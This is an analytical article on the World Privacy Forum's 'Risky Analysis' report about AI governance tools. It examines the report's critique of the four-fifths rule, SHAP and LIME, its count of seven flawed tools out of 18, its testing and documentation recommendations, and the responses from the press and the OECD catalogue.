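# The World Privacy Forum's "Risky Analysis" Report: Recommendations, Reception and Influence on AI Policy Bodies

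## What the report examined and found

Since about 2019, governments and international bodies have published questionnaires, scoring forms, purchasing rules and software for checking whether an AI system is fair, explainable or safe. *Risky Analysis* (Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon, 2023) calls these AI governance tools and reviewed a sample of them to see whether they were sound. Of the 18 tools studied in detail, 7 mentioned, recommended or contained at least one of three measuring methods that scholars had criticised. The report urged the bodies that publish such tools to test and document them.

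The World Privacy Forum, a US non-profit research group that has worked on privacy and data governance for more than 20 years, published the report on 15 December 2023. Dixon founded and directs the group, and Kaye, a journalist and researcher, is its deputy director. Both women belong to the network of AI experts at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), one of the institutions the report discusses, and Dixon sat on the expert group that drafted the OECD's AI principles.

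The OECD, an intergovernmental body in Paris with 38 member countries, adopted those principles in 2019. In 2023 it launched the Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI, an online collection that takes submissions from developers and third parties. The report also discusses two standards bodies at length. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, issued a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes technical and management standards for use worldwide. Kaye and Dixon drew on one of them, the ISO 9001 standard for quality management, for their remedies.

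### How Kaye and Dixon chose and read the tools

Kaye and Dixon define an AI governance tool as a "socio-technical" tool for mapping, measuring or managing AI systems and their risks in a way that puts trustworthy AI into practice. "Trustworthy AI" refers to aims such as fairness, transparency, robustness and accountability, found in documents such as the OECD principles. The definition excludes statutes, regulations and common law.

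"Risky Analysis" sorts the remaining tools into six types: practical guidance, self-assessment questions, procedural frameworks, technical frameworks, technical code or software, and tools that produce a score or classification. A tool can belong to several types, and a collection of tools counts as a seventh type, the catalogue. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which federal institutions must complete, is a questionnaire that produces a score. When the Canadian immigration department assessed a system for sorting visitor applications, it answered "yes" to the question of whether the system would replace human judgement. That answer added four points, and the system received a rating of level 2, moderate impact. Singapore's AI Verify, by contrast, is software that a company downloads and runs on its own model.

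Kaye and Dixon surveyed documents covering more than 30 tools and related items, focusing on those from national governments and multilateral organisations and excluding corporate tools. They judged that 18 fully met their definition. The World Privacy Forum's comparison chart of the 18 has four entries from the United States and three from Singapore. Two of the entries, from the OECD and the Inter-American Development Bank, are catalogues.

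Alongside the survey, the team reviewed scholarly literature from 2017 to 2023 on fairness and explainability tools and interviewed some of the researchers. According to *Risky Analysis*, Kaye's (2024) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the team used that literature to assess the tools. In practice, this meant identifying methods that scholars had faulted and looking for them in the tools, so the count would miss a tool that had only other defects. The research closed on 31 October 2023, apart from minor updates, but the team settled the wording of its definition on 10 November, so it did not fix the line between the 18 and the rest in advance.

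### The four-fifths rule

The first method comes from US employment practice. Four federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. An employer following the Guidelines calculates the share of applicants it selects from each race, sex or ethnic group, then divides each group's share by the highest share. If the result for a group is below 0.8, federal enforcement agencies generally regard it as evidence of adverse impact on that group.

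The ratio doesn't depend on how many people are involved. Suppose an employer has 10,000 applicants from each of two groups and selects 50% of one and 42% of the other. The ratio is 0.42/0.50 = 0.84, which passes. Yet the second group has 800 fewer successful applicants, and the gap is about eleven times its standard error, far too large for chance to explain. If the employer instead has ten applicants from each group and selects five from one and three from the other, the ratio is 0.6, which fails. But if the employer had chosen those eight people at random, the two groups would have differed by at least two places about 65% of the time.

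Under the Guidelines, a difference smaller than the four-fifths threshold can still amount to adverse impact, and a larger one may not. The EEOC's chair, Charlotte Burrows, told a conference in June 2023 that the rule was only "a check", one standard that investigators use at the start. A program that reports a pass at 0.8 and a fail at 0.79 applies the rule without that discretion.

The result also depends on which groups the user compares. Kaye and Dixon describe what Michael Kearns and colleagues call "fairness gerrymandering", where a system looks fair when each group is checked separately but is unfair to a combination of groups. For example, if there are 100 applicants in each of four categories, a model might select 75 Black men, 75 white women, 25 Black women and 25 white men. The selection rate would be 50% for Black applicants, white applicants, men and women, so the four-fifths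 ratio would be 1.0 by race and by sex. Yet Black women would be selected at a third of the rate of Black men.

The rule entered AI software through a 2015 paper in which Michael Feldman and colleagues adopted a generalised version of it to detect and remove disparate impact in data. The repair process in BlackBoxAuditing, an open-source package, is based on that paper. So is the Disparate Impact Remover, an algorithm in AI Fairness 360, a toolkit that IBM developed and gave to the Linux Foundation in 2020. Aequitas, a bias-auditing toolkit from the University of Chicago, is based on a 2018 paper that suggests the same 80% benchmark. Kaye and Dixon mainly object that a guideline for American hiring is now used in software for other decisions and other countries, often where the user cannot see it. Elizabeth Watkins and colleagues, whom they cite, call this "epistemic trespassing".

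The US government has since begun to withdraw support for the rule. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued a legal opinion that the Guidelines' disparate-impact framework is inconsistent with Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The government's personnel office then removed references to the Guidelines from its own regulations, effective 31 July. The law firm NT Lakis expected this to have limited effect on private employers. The EEOC plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines. Its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review, which noted that other agencies could continue to apply the Guidelines. Ogletree, another law firm, pointed out that such an agenda states an intention and does not change the law. If the EEOC does rescind those parts, fairness software will still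 contain the 80% threshold after the commission has withdrawn its own guidance on it, which will strengthen Kaye and Dixon's point about lost context.

### SHAP and LIME

The other two methods, SHAP (Shapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), are for explaining what a model has done. A bank's model may refuse a loan, for example, and nobody at the bank can say why because the model combines many inputs in complicated ways. SHAP and LIME work with almost any type of model, and people typically use them to explain a single output, such as that refusal.

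SHAP takes its formula from game theory. In 1951 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. In SHAP the model's inputs, or features, stand in for the players and the prediction for the proceeds. Take a model with two features, A and B. With neither feature the output is 0, with A alone it is 10, with B alone 20, and with both 50. The method adds the features in every possible order and averages what each contributes:

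- A first, then B: A adds 10 and B adds 40.
- B first, then A: B adds 20 and A adds 30.

A's share is (10 + 30)/2 = 20 and B's is (40 + 20)/2 = 30, which together make up the 50.

The shares add up exactly, but they are easy to misread. A's share is 20, yet adding A to an empty model raises the output by 10, and removing it from the full model lowers the output by 30. Twenty of the 50 points appear only when both features are present, and the formula splits those points evenly without marking them as joint. The amount of computation also grows quickly, since *n* features form 2ⁿ combinations. Twenty features give more than a million, so practical versions estimate the shares.

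Kaye and Dixon also describe two problems with how people use and interpret the scores. Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues found that the result depends on the analyst's judgement about which features count as players and which are redundant. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues surveyed data scientists who used SHAP-based tools and found that many could not accurately describe what the scores represented, and that some trusted the tools because they were popular.

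LIME, which dates from 2016, explains a decision by sampling similar cases. For the refused loan, it creates many artificial applicants by randomly altering the real applicant's details, such as income and debts. It runs the complex model on each of them, gives more weight to those most like the real applicant, and fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to the results. The weights in that sum, such as those for income and debt, are the explanation. A second run generates different artificial applicants, so the weights can change. If the sample is small, or the complex model's output changes abruptly near the case, even the order of the reasons may change.

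Kaye and Dixon, relying on an interview with the computer scientist Tim Miller, state that a repeated run will give a different explanation. This is slightly overstated, because a user can fix the random numbers to get the same answer every time, and a larger sample reduces the variation. But fixing the random numbers only hides the explanation's dependence on which numbers were drawn, so a weaker form of the criticism still holds.

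Both methods test the model with artificial inputs, so a dishonest developer can fool them. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how to build a model that discriminates on real cases but detects the artificial ones and gives harmless outputs for them.

The faults in SHAP and LIME are serious, but they differ in kind from the problem with the four-fifths rule. Kaye and Dixon borrow the term "off-label" from medicine, where it means prescribing a drug for a purpose other than the approved one. The term fits the use of a US hiring guideline in a lending tool, but it fits SHAP and LIME poorly, since their designers built them to explain machine-learning models and the surveyed tools recommend them for that purpose. (Shapley's original formula did have another purpose, which Kaye and Dixon treat as relevant.) The complaint about SHAP and LIME is that they do their intended job unreliably.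 The report counts both kinds of problem in one total, under the phrase "off-label, unsuitable, or out-of-context".

### The seven tools

Kaye and Dixon searched the 18 tools for SHAP, LIME and the four-fifths rule, and for the three toolkits that have the rule built in. Including the toolkits affected the count because only one of the 18 tools appeared to mention the rule by name. They found at least one of these items in seven tools, or 38.9%, which they report as "more than 38%".

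| Publisher | Tool | Methods or toolkits counted | How they appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChileCompra, Chile's procurement directorate | Standard bidding terms for AI projects | LIME | A suggestion among other explanation methods |
| Inter-American Development Bank | fAIr LAC in a box | Shapley values | A handbook passage and a detailed workbook section |
| NITI Aayog, an Indian government body | Responsible AI approach document, Part 1 | SHAP, LIME | A brief mention |
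| Monetary Authority of Singapore | Veritas fairness methodology | Aequitas, AI Fairness 360, SHAP, LIME | Mentions in guidance, along with the four-fifths rule |
| Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority | AI Verify | AI Fairness 360, SHAP | A SHAP plugin in the software; both in the 2022 pilot package |
| US Government Accountability Office (GAO) | AI accountability framework | AI Fairness 360 | An example of ethical guidance |
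| OECD | Catalogue of Tools and Metrics | All three methods | 15 catalogue entries |

The OECD catalogue counts as one of the seven tools, regardless of how many of its entries are faulty. Kaye and Dixon list nine entries under SHAP, three under LIME and three under the four-fifths rule, for a total of 15, but in their Findings section they give "at least 12". The lower figure most likely leaves out the three four-fifths entries, since elsewhere they count 12 entries for SHAP and LIME alone.

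The count of 15 is approximate. SHAP and LIME each appear twice, once as a tool and once as a metric. The footnotes cite two catalogue pages each for AI Fairness 360 and InterpretML, a Microsoft package that offers both SHAP and LIME, so the list covers 17 pages. Two of the nine SHAP entries, Data Shapley and Beta Shapley, use Shapley's formula to estimate the value of training data rather than to explain predictions. Kaye and Dixon do not give the size of the catalogue, so the count cannot be converted into a share of its contents.

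### How much the count can bear

A mention of one of the methods was enough for a tool to count toward the total, and the seven tools differ greatly in how far they commit their users to a method. AI Verify and the Inter-American Development Bank's toolkit are the strongest cases because both provide SHAP ready to use. The weakest is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework*, which lists AI Fairness 360 in a footnote as one of three examples of guidance on ethical principles that an organisation might consider when setting its goals. The footnote does not mention the four-fifths rule or the Disparate Impact Remover. AI Fairness 360 contains more than 70 fairness metrics and 10 algorithms for reducing bias, according to the OECD's catalogue page *IBM AI Fairness 360*, and Kaye and Dixon's objection concerns one of those algorithms. Without the GAO framework, the total would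 be 6 of 18, or 33%.

Two other documents on the list show some of the caution that Kaye and Dixon wanted. An earlier Veritas paper from Singapore said that developers could use LIME or SHAP, but warned that they "may themselves introduce bias". Chile's bidding terms, which Kaye and Dixon praise elsewhere in the report, require the purchasing agency to consider which fairness metrics suit the problem rather than leave that choice to the vendor. In a simple tally of mentions, these documents count the same as one that recommends a method without any warning.

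The percentage also depends on which 18 tools the report counted. In one place the report gives the figure as a share of the "AI governance tools reviewed in this report", though it reviewed more than 30 tools and related items. The UK government's portfolio of AI assurance techniques, which is much like the OECD's collection, includes a case study that uses SHAP. Kaye and Dixon criticise the portfolio for this but leave it out of the 18. Including it would make the result 8 of 19, or 42%. They did not choose the sample at random, and they acknowledge that it is "not the universe of all tools", so the 38% figure is not an estimate of the share of governance tools worldwide that are faulty.

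One of the report's supporting figures is wrong. Kaye and Dixon write that six tools from national governments refer to SHAP or LIME, and that a multilateral organisation's catalogue has 12 more items. Their footnote names the six, but only four come from national governments: Chile's bidding terms, India's approach document and the two Singaporean tools. The other two are the Inter-American Development Bank's toolkit and the OECD catalogue, which the sentence counts twice. The report's table of seven tools lists the same four. The error does not affect the total of seven, but anyone who quotes the sentence will overstate how many governments were involved.

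"Risky Analysis" does not measure the tools' consequences. One of its aims was to learn how far the tools met their stated objectives, but it reports no such result for any of the 18. It also does not measure how often people use the tools or trace a wrong decision to one of them. On the four-fifths rule, it states that nobody knows how many users of the software understand where the 80% figure comes from, or would stop using it if they did. The evidence for harm is indirect, consisting of research showing that the methods can mislead and official documents that pass the methods on.

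In discussing the OECD catalogue, Kaye and Dixon acknowledge "differences in opinion among researchers and practitioners" over how well these measures work in practice. One source they cite, from the software company Domino Data Lab, calls SHAP and LIME "great explainers" with pros and cons. Christoph Molnar and colleagues, whom they also cite, see value in SHAP but warn that it can lead to wrong conclusions "if applied incorrectly". On that view, a publisher could keep SHAP in its guidance if it told users what the scores mean and when to distrust them.

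## What the report recommended, and to whom

Kaye and Dixon make their recommendations in a chapter on "Pathways", which starts by comparing governance tools with the products of older industries. They argue that the people who make and publish these tools should borrow from the older industries' systems. Engineers, drug makers and nuclear operators follow quality controls for testing products, recording results and correcting faults. Consumer goods usually come with a label, instructions and somewhere to complain. Many governance tools lack some or all of these.

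"Risky Analysis" attributes the faults in AI governance tools partly to the fact that the researchers who know a method is unreliable are often not the people who publish or use it. It therefore recommends that developers test their tools and document the results, and that catalogue hosts look for that evidence. It asks NIST and the OECD to work out what counts as good testing and cataloguing. The aim is what the report calls an "evaluation environment", a body of shared tests, standards and evidence for checking the tools themselves.

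### A testing cycle for developers

ISO 9001 is a quality management standard for organisations of any kind. It uses a loop called Plan-Do-Check-Act, in which an organisation decides what a process should achieve, carries it out, compares the result with the plan, and changes the process accordingly. Kaye and Dixon worked from the 2015 edition, which ISO replaced in 2026. According to the American National Standards Institute's guide *ISO 9001:2026*, the revision mainly makes editorial improvements and clarifications and keeps the principle of continual improvement, so the advice still applies.

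The standard leaves each organisation to decide what the steps involve, and Kaye and Dixon specified them for governance tools. A hypothetical case shows what those steps would require. A US company sells a program that scores hiring decisions for bias using the four-fifths rule, passing any ratio of 0.8 or more. A bank in another country wants to use it for loan approvals.

Planning starts with the tool's purpose and where people will use it. The testers assess the risks, choose criteria such as accuracy, privacy and ease of interpretation, and select varied data that represent real cases. They also set the minimum performance they will accept. The bank already has a problem at this step, because it wants to know whether it is refusing people who would have repaid, and the company built the program to find unequal hiring rates. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is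 not disparate impact*, warn against this kind of transfer. The program's list of US racial groups may also leave out groups that face discrimination in the bank's country. Suppose the bank goes ahead with testing and requires the program to detect bias in at least 90 of 100 test sets in which bank staff have planted it.

In the Do step, the testers run the experiments using a method they can publish. One test set might hold 1,000 loan applicants from each of two groups, with 600 in each group who could repay. The lending model approves 540 of those 600 in the first group and 390 in the second. It also approves 60 of the 400 in each group who could not repay. The approval rates are 60% and 45%, their ratio is 0.75, and the program correctly reports a failure.

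Kaye and Dixon also ask for adversarial testing, in which someone tries to make the tool give a wrong answer. Here a tester might approve 45 more loans in the second group, all to applicants who could not repay. That would raise the group's approval rate to 49.5% and the ratio to 0.825, so the program would report a pass. But the model still rejects 210 people in the second group who could have repaid, compared with 60 in the first. If tricks and gaps like this reduce the program's detections to 70 out of 100, it falls short of the bank's cut-off.

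The Check step is a review of the testing. Kaye and Dixon want reviewers to ask how many data sets and settings the testers tried. They suggest bringing in outside experts, who would also examine the tool's documentation and advertising. Someone who knows lending would ask how the bank decided which applicants "could repay". A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it has to estimate the answer for applicants it refused, and past discrimination may have distorted those estimates. The bank might have to repeat the tests with different estimates.

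In the final step, Act, the testers publish their method and results in a form that non-experts can follow. The developer discloses who paid for the tool, invites feedback on it and revises it. The US company might add a warning against using the program for lending, or a second score that compares approval rates among applicants likely to repay. The cycle would then start again with the new version.

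Kaye and Dixon don't say who is responsible for adversarial testing. They write that developers can run the tests before release, and that publishers, users or researchers can run them afterwards. In this case, the US company may never hear of the bank, and the bank may assume that the company has already done the testing.

### The limits of ISO 9001

An organisation that follows ISO 9001 can hire an outside body to certify that it does, but customers can easily assume the certificate covers more than it does. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement from ISO and the International Accreditation Forum, explains that the standard sets requirements for an organisation's "quality management system, not for its products". (A document covering management systems in general replaced the statement in 2019.) A certified organisation should understand what its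 customers need, monitor its products and correct faults. The US company could do all of this, and satisfy every employer that bought its program, while the 0.8 threshold remained a poor guide to fair lending.

The definition of quality that Kaye and Dixon take from the standard has the same weakness. It defines quality as the degree to which an object's characteristics fulfil requirements. If the requirement is to calculate a ratio of selection rates, a program that does so correctly has high quality, even when the ratio is the wrong thing to calculate.

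Testing laboratories work to a more demanding standard, ISO/IEC 17025, which covers technical competence as well as management so that a laboratory can "consistently deliver technically valid test results", according to a statement reproduced on NIST's *Joint ISO-ILAC-IAF Communique on 17025* (2010) page. This standard is arguably a closer model for governance tools, since many of them are measuring instruments.

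This objection is weaker against Kaye and Dixon's version of the cycle than against the standard alone. They suggest ISO 9001 as a starting point and don't tell developers to seek certification. Their Plan and Do steps also call for evidence about the tool, including performance cut-offs and adversarial tests. But ISO 9001 itself doesn't require this evidence, so a developer could adopt the standard, skip these additions, and truthfully advertise a certificate that doesn't show whether its metric works.

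### What each tool should come with

Kaye and Dixon noticed that documentation varied widely from tool to tool, although they had not set out to study it. They want developers to supply:

- the tool's purpose, its intended users, and the contexts in which people should and should not use it;
- the developer's name, the release date and a version history;
- instructions, technical details and worked examples;
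- the results of any validation tests, with measures of validity and reliability;
- an idea of how difficult the tool is to use, and what it costs to use it and validate the results;
- a data policy, covering the data behind the tool, any data it collects and whether the developer trains other models on them;
- a contact for support and a procedure for complaints;
- a statement of funding and conflicts of interest.

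These items come from two lists in *Risky Analysis* that do not match. The summary near the front includes validation results, costs and a data policy. The template in the "Pathways" chapter, which a developer is more likely to copy, has eight headings, but none for those three items. The bank would have needed the validation results most. If the company had included one line saying that it had tested its program only on US hiring data, the bank might not have had to find this out itself.

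The conflict-of-interest statement would name whoever funded, provided and published the tool. For some software, it might also name who is authorized to change the code. Kaye and Dixon extend the idea to companies that donate software for open-source use, as IBM did with AI Fairness 360. They describe freedom from conflicts as "a quality measure that is readily achievable", which is too optimistic because their main proposal, disclosure, lets readers take the developer's interest into account but doesn't remove it.

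### A fuller record for catalogue hosts

Kaye and Dixon call the hosts of tool collections "gatekeepers" and say they are responsible for ensuring that the tools they list are fit for purpose. They also want hosts to require thorough documentation before listing any tool, even a simple one. They revised the OECD's own framework as a model for the catalogue entries.

That framework appeared in the OECD's *Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2021). A working group from the OECD's expert network developed it between February 2020 and March 2021, drawing on a survey with 75 submissions, 51% from the private sector. It is essentially a form with seven sections: the tool's description, origin, category, scope, alignment with AI principles, potential for adoption, and incentives for use. Under the 2021 plan, organisations would submit their own tools and OECD staff would vet the information for accuracy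 and neutrality. The form was meant to help people compare tools, and *Tools for Trustworthy AI* states that it "does not aim to provide any qualitative assessment".

Kaye and Dixon rearranged the form into ten sections. Comparing the two versions field by field shows what they kept and what they added.

| Section of the adapted form | Kept from the OECD's form | Added |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Name, description, link, organisation, country, date | Context of use, link to documentation |
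| Technical specifications | Type of tool, platform, life-cycle stages | Nothing |
| Target audience | Users, policy areas, geographical scope | Affected communities as possible users |
| Usability and accessibility | Resources needed | Ease of use, accessibility standards |
| Trustworthiness metrics | Alignment with AI principles | Ethics, privacy and security measures |
| Performance and effectiveness | Maturity | Validity and reliability, case studies, user reviews |
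| Update and maintenance | How the tool is kept up to date | Availability of support |
| Cost and licensing | Licence or fee | Cost of testing |
| Data policy | Nothing | The whole section |
| Transparency and conflict of interest | Nothing | The whole section |

The OECD had already planned to add case studies at a later stage, including each tool's strengths and weaknesses, so this recommendation was not entirely new. The field for validity and reliability matters most. It would record how well a tool meets both its own goals and those of policy, and an accurate entry for the hiring program would show that nobody had validated it for loans. The field would also change the work of the OECD's staff, who can look up a publication date or a licence but would have to run tests, or find someone who could, to confirm a claim of validity. If developers filled in this field themselves, the catalogue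 would publish their opinions of their own products.

The new section on data policy covers what control users have over their data, whether the tool trains on data and whether users have a choice about that. The section on conflicts of interest covers funding, commercial interests and affiliations. The OECD's working group shows why affiliations matter, since two of its three co-chairs worked for Microsoft and IBM, and those companies made 5 of the 11 technical tools that the OECD paper lists as examples, including AI Fairness 360 and InterpretML. The list isn't evidence of favouritism, because the paper names the co-chairs' employers and both companies were prominent makers of such tools. But Kaye and Dixon's notice applies to each tool, so it wouldn't cover the people who design or run the catalogue.

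Kaye and Dixon also dropped some fields from the OECD's plan, including one for a tool's expected benefits and one for "enforcement mechanisms", such as an ethics board, certification or a regulator. The second would have shown readers whether anyone made users apply the tool properly. The OECD also planned to remove a tool if its developer gave no response or update for two consecutive years. Kaye and Dixon's form records how often a developer updates a tool but has no such rule. Neither scheme provides for removing a tool because tests have shown it to be faulty.

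The OECD and Kaye and Dixon disagree about what a catalogue is for. The OECD designed its catalogue as a directory, which can list disputed tools as long as it describes them accurately. Kaye and Dixon think the host should be responsible for what it lists. Their view is more persuasive if users take a listing as a sign of approval, but they offer no direct evidence that users do. The OECD's own wording makes that mistake easy. Its *What are the tools for implementing trustworthy AI?* introduces the project as "a framework to evaluate different approaches" and explains only much later that the project isn't designed to assess a tool's quality.

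### The requests to NIST and the OECD

Kaye and Dixon urge NIST to gather evidence about governance tools in the settings where people use them, and to recommend a process for developing, evaluating and using the tools. They ask the OECD to bring together stakeholders from different countries and turn its 2021 framework into a "definitive best-practice framework" for anyone who publishes tools or catalogues. In the invented case, NIST would advise on how to test the hiring program, and the OECD would advise on what a catalogue should require before listing it.

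Both bodies would be giving advice that a developer or host could ignore. Both also publish tools that Kaye and Dixon reviewed, and the OECD's catalogue is one of the seven they criticised, so each would be helping to write rules for its own work. The OECD could apply a new framework to its catalogue without waiting for legislation, but no outside body would check whether it had done so. As a safeguard, Kaye and Dixon propose a consensus process open to many parties. The OECD's existing process includes governments, industry, trade unions and civil society.

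### Measurement modelling for policymakers

Kaye and Dixon recommend that policymakers use measurement modelling, a way of checking whether a metric measures what a policy is meant to achieve. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied it to AI in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019). Social scientists often study things they cannot observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, and infer them from things they can, such as income. A measurement model is the statistical link between the two, and writing it down makes the assumptions explicit. Jacobs and Wallach treat fairness as another of these unobservable "constructs".

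An evaluator then checks the measure for reliability, meaning that repeated measurements agree, and for validity, meaning that it captures the right thing. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models to judge other systems' output, lists five components of validity from Jacobs and Wallach's work. Applied to the bank's use of the hiring ratio, they would work roughly as follows:

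- **Content validity:** whether the measure covers everything relevant. The ratio leaves out ability to repay.
- **Convergent validity:** whether it agrees with other measures of the same thing. The bank could compare it with the gap in approvals among people who could repay.
- **Discriminant validity:** whether it is picking up something else. The ratio might fall because one group has lower incomes.
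- **Predictive validity:** whether it predicts related outcomes, such as discrimination complaints that a regulator upholds.
- **Hypothesis validity:** whether it fits what people already know. The ratio should improve when the bank drops a rule known to discriminate.

The ratio is perfectly reliable, because the same approvals always produce the same number, but it has a validity problem at the bank. LIME has a reliability problem because its explanations change, so the two criticisms in *Risky Analysis* call for different tests.

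Kaye and Dixon give the example of software that infers job applicants' personalities. They cite an audit of two such systems by Alene Rhea and colleagues, who found "substantial instability with respect to key facets of measurement" and concluded that neither was a valid test. If a system rates an applicant as conscientious from one copy of a CV and careless from another, its score can't measure the applicant's character.

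Measurement modelling cannot determine the policy goal. One bank may want equal approval rates for all groups, and another may want equal treatment of everyone who can repay. The banks need different metrics, and in the adversarial test above they would reach different verdicts on the same loans. If lawmakers require a system to be "fair" without saying which goal they mean, they leave that choice to the people who write the software.

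### Costs, deadlines and enforcement

Kaye and Dixon do not estimate the cost of their recommendations. A large company could afford outside reviewers, several data sets and adversarial tests, but a university group that maintains a free tool might not. Strict requirements could therefore leave the catalogues with a higher share of corporate tools. Kaye and Dixon set no deadlines, though they hope a strong body of evidence will emerge "within the next few years", and they propose no penalties for ignoring the advice. The comparison with medicines does not hold here, because a drug regulator can refuse to approve a product or order it off the market, while Kaye and Dixon propose similar testing without such a regulator. They mention codes of conduct approved by regulators, like those under the EU's data protection law, as another option, but do not develop the idea.

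In their defence, Kaye and Dixon present the proposals as a "starting point" and acknowledge that there is "limited knowledge" about how existing standards work when applied to governance tools. That is a good reason not to make a test compulsory, since one chosen in 2023 might have locked in a poor method, as software developers did when they built the four-fifths rule into their products. It is a weaker reason not to require documentation, since a developer needs no new research to state who funded a tool, when it last changed and where to complain. Kaye and Dixon call documentation an area "where rapid improvements may be achieved". They could have asked the OECD to require those details by a fixed date and to remove any entry that still lacked them.

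## How the press, the OECD and the tool catalogues responded

Kaye and Dixon had no power to enforce their recommendations, so the report's effect depended on who read it and how the publishers it criticised responded. The trade press covered it soon after its release, and in one of the articles an OECD official agreed with the report's concerns. More than two years later, the OECD's catalogue still listed SHAP and LIME without a warning, and its description of SHAP had become more flattering.

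### Press coverage

The report's main finding was that 7 of 18 tools at least mentioned one of three disputed methods, but journalists tended to overstate it. VentureBeat, a technology news site, wrote that 38% of the tools included "faulty fixes", meaning tools and techniques that were "problematic or ineffective". Kaye and Dixon had not tested whether any of the 18 tools was effective. VentureBeat also wrote that the US Government Accountability Office had "touted" AI Fairness 360, but the agency had only listed it in a footnote. It paraphrased Kaye as saying that the four-fifths rule appeared in tools used in India, but the report's table of seven tools links India only with SHAP and LIME.

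In *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, an article for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), Andrews wrote that more than a third of the tools had "critical flaws". She then described unsuitable uses, poor vetting and missing documentation as if the figure included them all, but the figure, 38%, covers only the disputed methods. She also repeated the report's mistaken claim that six tools from national governments referred to SHAP or LIME, when the correct number is four.

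Biometric Update's *WPF calls for NIST and OECD to take over standard-setting* followed the report more closely, quoting its statement that the tools "either mention, recommend, or incorporate" a disputed method. But it said the review covered more than 30 tools and omitted that the 38% figure was based on 18. A reader who applied 38% to 30 tools would get 11 or 12 faulty ones instead of seven.

Some of the exaggeration began with the authors. In her summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Kaye describes the key finding as "Faulty AI Fixes and Off-Label Measures". In *How To Assess AI Governance Tools* (Hendrix, 2024), an interview published on 28 January 2024, she first said that 38% of the tools "included faulty AI fixes". She later said, more accurately, that those tools mentioned SHAP or LIME, or suggested using them or methods with the 80% rule built in.

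In the interview and the summary, the authors describe their own work, so neither counts as independent support. The Montreal institute also had earlier ties to the project through its founder, Abhishek Gupta, who was one of the report's four named reviewers, and through Kaye, who had been an intern there in 2019.

None of the three news articles quotes an outside specialist on whether the criticism of SHAP, LIME or the four-fifths rule was fair, so their readers didn't learn that practitioners disagree about how well these methods work, a disagreement the report acknowledges. The report also appears in Ecosyste.ms' *awesome machine learning interpretability*, a list of resources for people who build and check models. Its inclusion shows that someone in the field thought it worth reading, but the list includes no assessment of its findings.

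### The OECD's reply

Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's working party on AI governance, said in Andrews's article that the OECD was aware of the report's concerns and agreed with them. She said it could not vet every tool in the catalogue and did not endorse or recommend any of them. The OECD was working on a way for people to report possible problems with a tool, she said. It also took feedback on specific tools and on options for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make fail) applications such as LIME and SHAP.

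Andrews paraphrased all of this, so it is hard to tell which concerns Perset had in mind. Perset may have agreed that SHAP can mislead people, or only that the catalogue needed better information. She conceded little on the main dispute, whether a host should be responsible for the quality of what it lists.

A way to report problems would take less work than vetting, but it depends on people who know about the faults using it. A bank employee who finds SHAP in the catalogue is unlikely to report a fault she has never heard of, and a computer scientist who knows about the fault may never visit the catalogue.

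Kaye described the reply slightly more generously than Andrews did. She told Hendrix that the OECD wanted to ease some of the problems and had talked about "better documentation and things like that". In Andrews's version, Perset promised a way to report problems and did not mention documentation.

Dixon was also optimistic. She told VentureBeat that the OECD had "already indicated a willingness to work with us", and that concentrated effort could bring meaningful improvements across the field "within even six months", which would have been mid-June 2024, counting from publication.

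Both authors were well placed to know what the OECD was willing to do. Kaye contributed to its Expert Group on AI Risk and Accountability, and Dixon served in several groups, including one on AI futures. According to Andrews, Dixon had also helped create the catalogue. These ties probably made it easier to get a reply. They also make the OECD's agreement weaker evidence that the report persuaded outsiders, since both were already advising it. But Dixon was criticising a project she had worked on, which is some reason to take the criticism seriously.

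### What happened to the disputed entries

At least eight of the 15 entries that Kaye and Dixon objected to were still in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* between November 2025 and February 2026. Four are metrics that use Shapley's formula: SHAP, ShapleyVIC, Beta Shapley and Data Shapley. The other four are the LIME metric, the SHAP software, AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas. It is unclear whether the remaining seven, which include BlackBoxAuditing and InterpretML, are still there.

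Dated copies of the OECD's SHAP metric entry from April 2024 and September 2025 both describe SHAP in two sentences as a method that gives each feature an importance value for a particular prediction. Neither copy includes a warning about context or misuse, so this entry, at least, had not improved by Dixon's six-month mark or for more than a year afterwards.

By November 2025 the catalogue had a new description, which calls SHAP a "theoretically sound approach for interpreting complex models". In February 2026 the entry still had no warning, and the OECD displayed the description with 18,717 citations, 11,500 stars on GitHub (the site where developers share code) and 1,800 forks (copies made by other developers).

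"Theoretically sound" is defensible if it means that Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies certain mathematical conditions. But Kaye and Dixon's objection was about how people interpret the scores, which a proof of uniqueness doesn't address. The new text also misstates the conditions as local accuracy, consistency and "feature independence". Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, called the third condition "missingness", which roughly means that a feature absent from the input receives no credit. Some versions of SHAP assume feature independence to simplify the calculation, and this can distort the scores when features such as income and debt are correlated.

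In its more detailed LIME entry from the same month, the OECD describes the method step by step and says that LIME can "accurately capture" the original model's decision-making in the case being explained. It recommends the method for helping people to trust decisions in healthcare, finance and law. It does not mention that a second run on the same case can produce different reasons.

The LIME and SHAP metric entries show identical citation, star and fork counts, although they describe different methods from different papers. At least one set must be wrong. SHAP's is probably wrong, because a month earlier the OECD's separate software entry, *SHAP*, had shown 18,389 stars and 2,777 forks.

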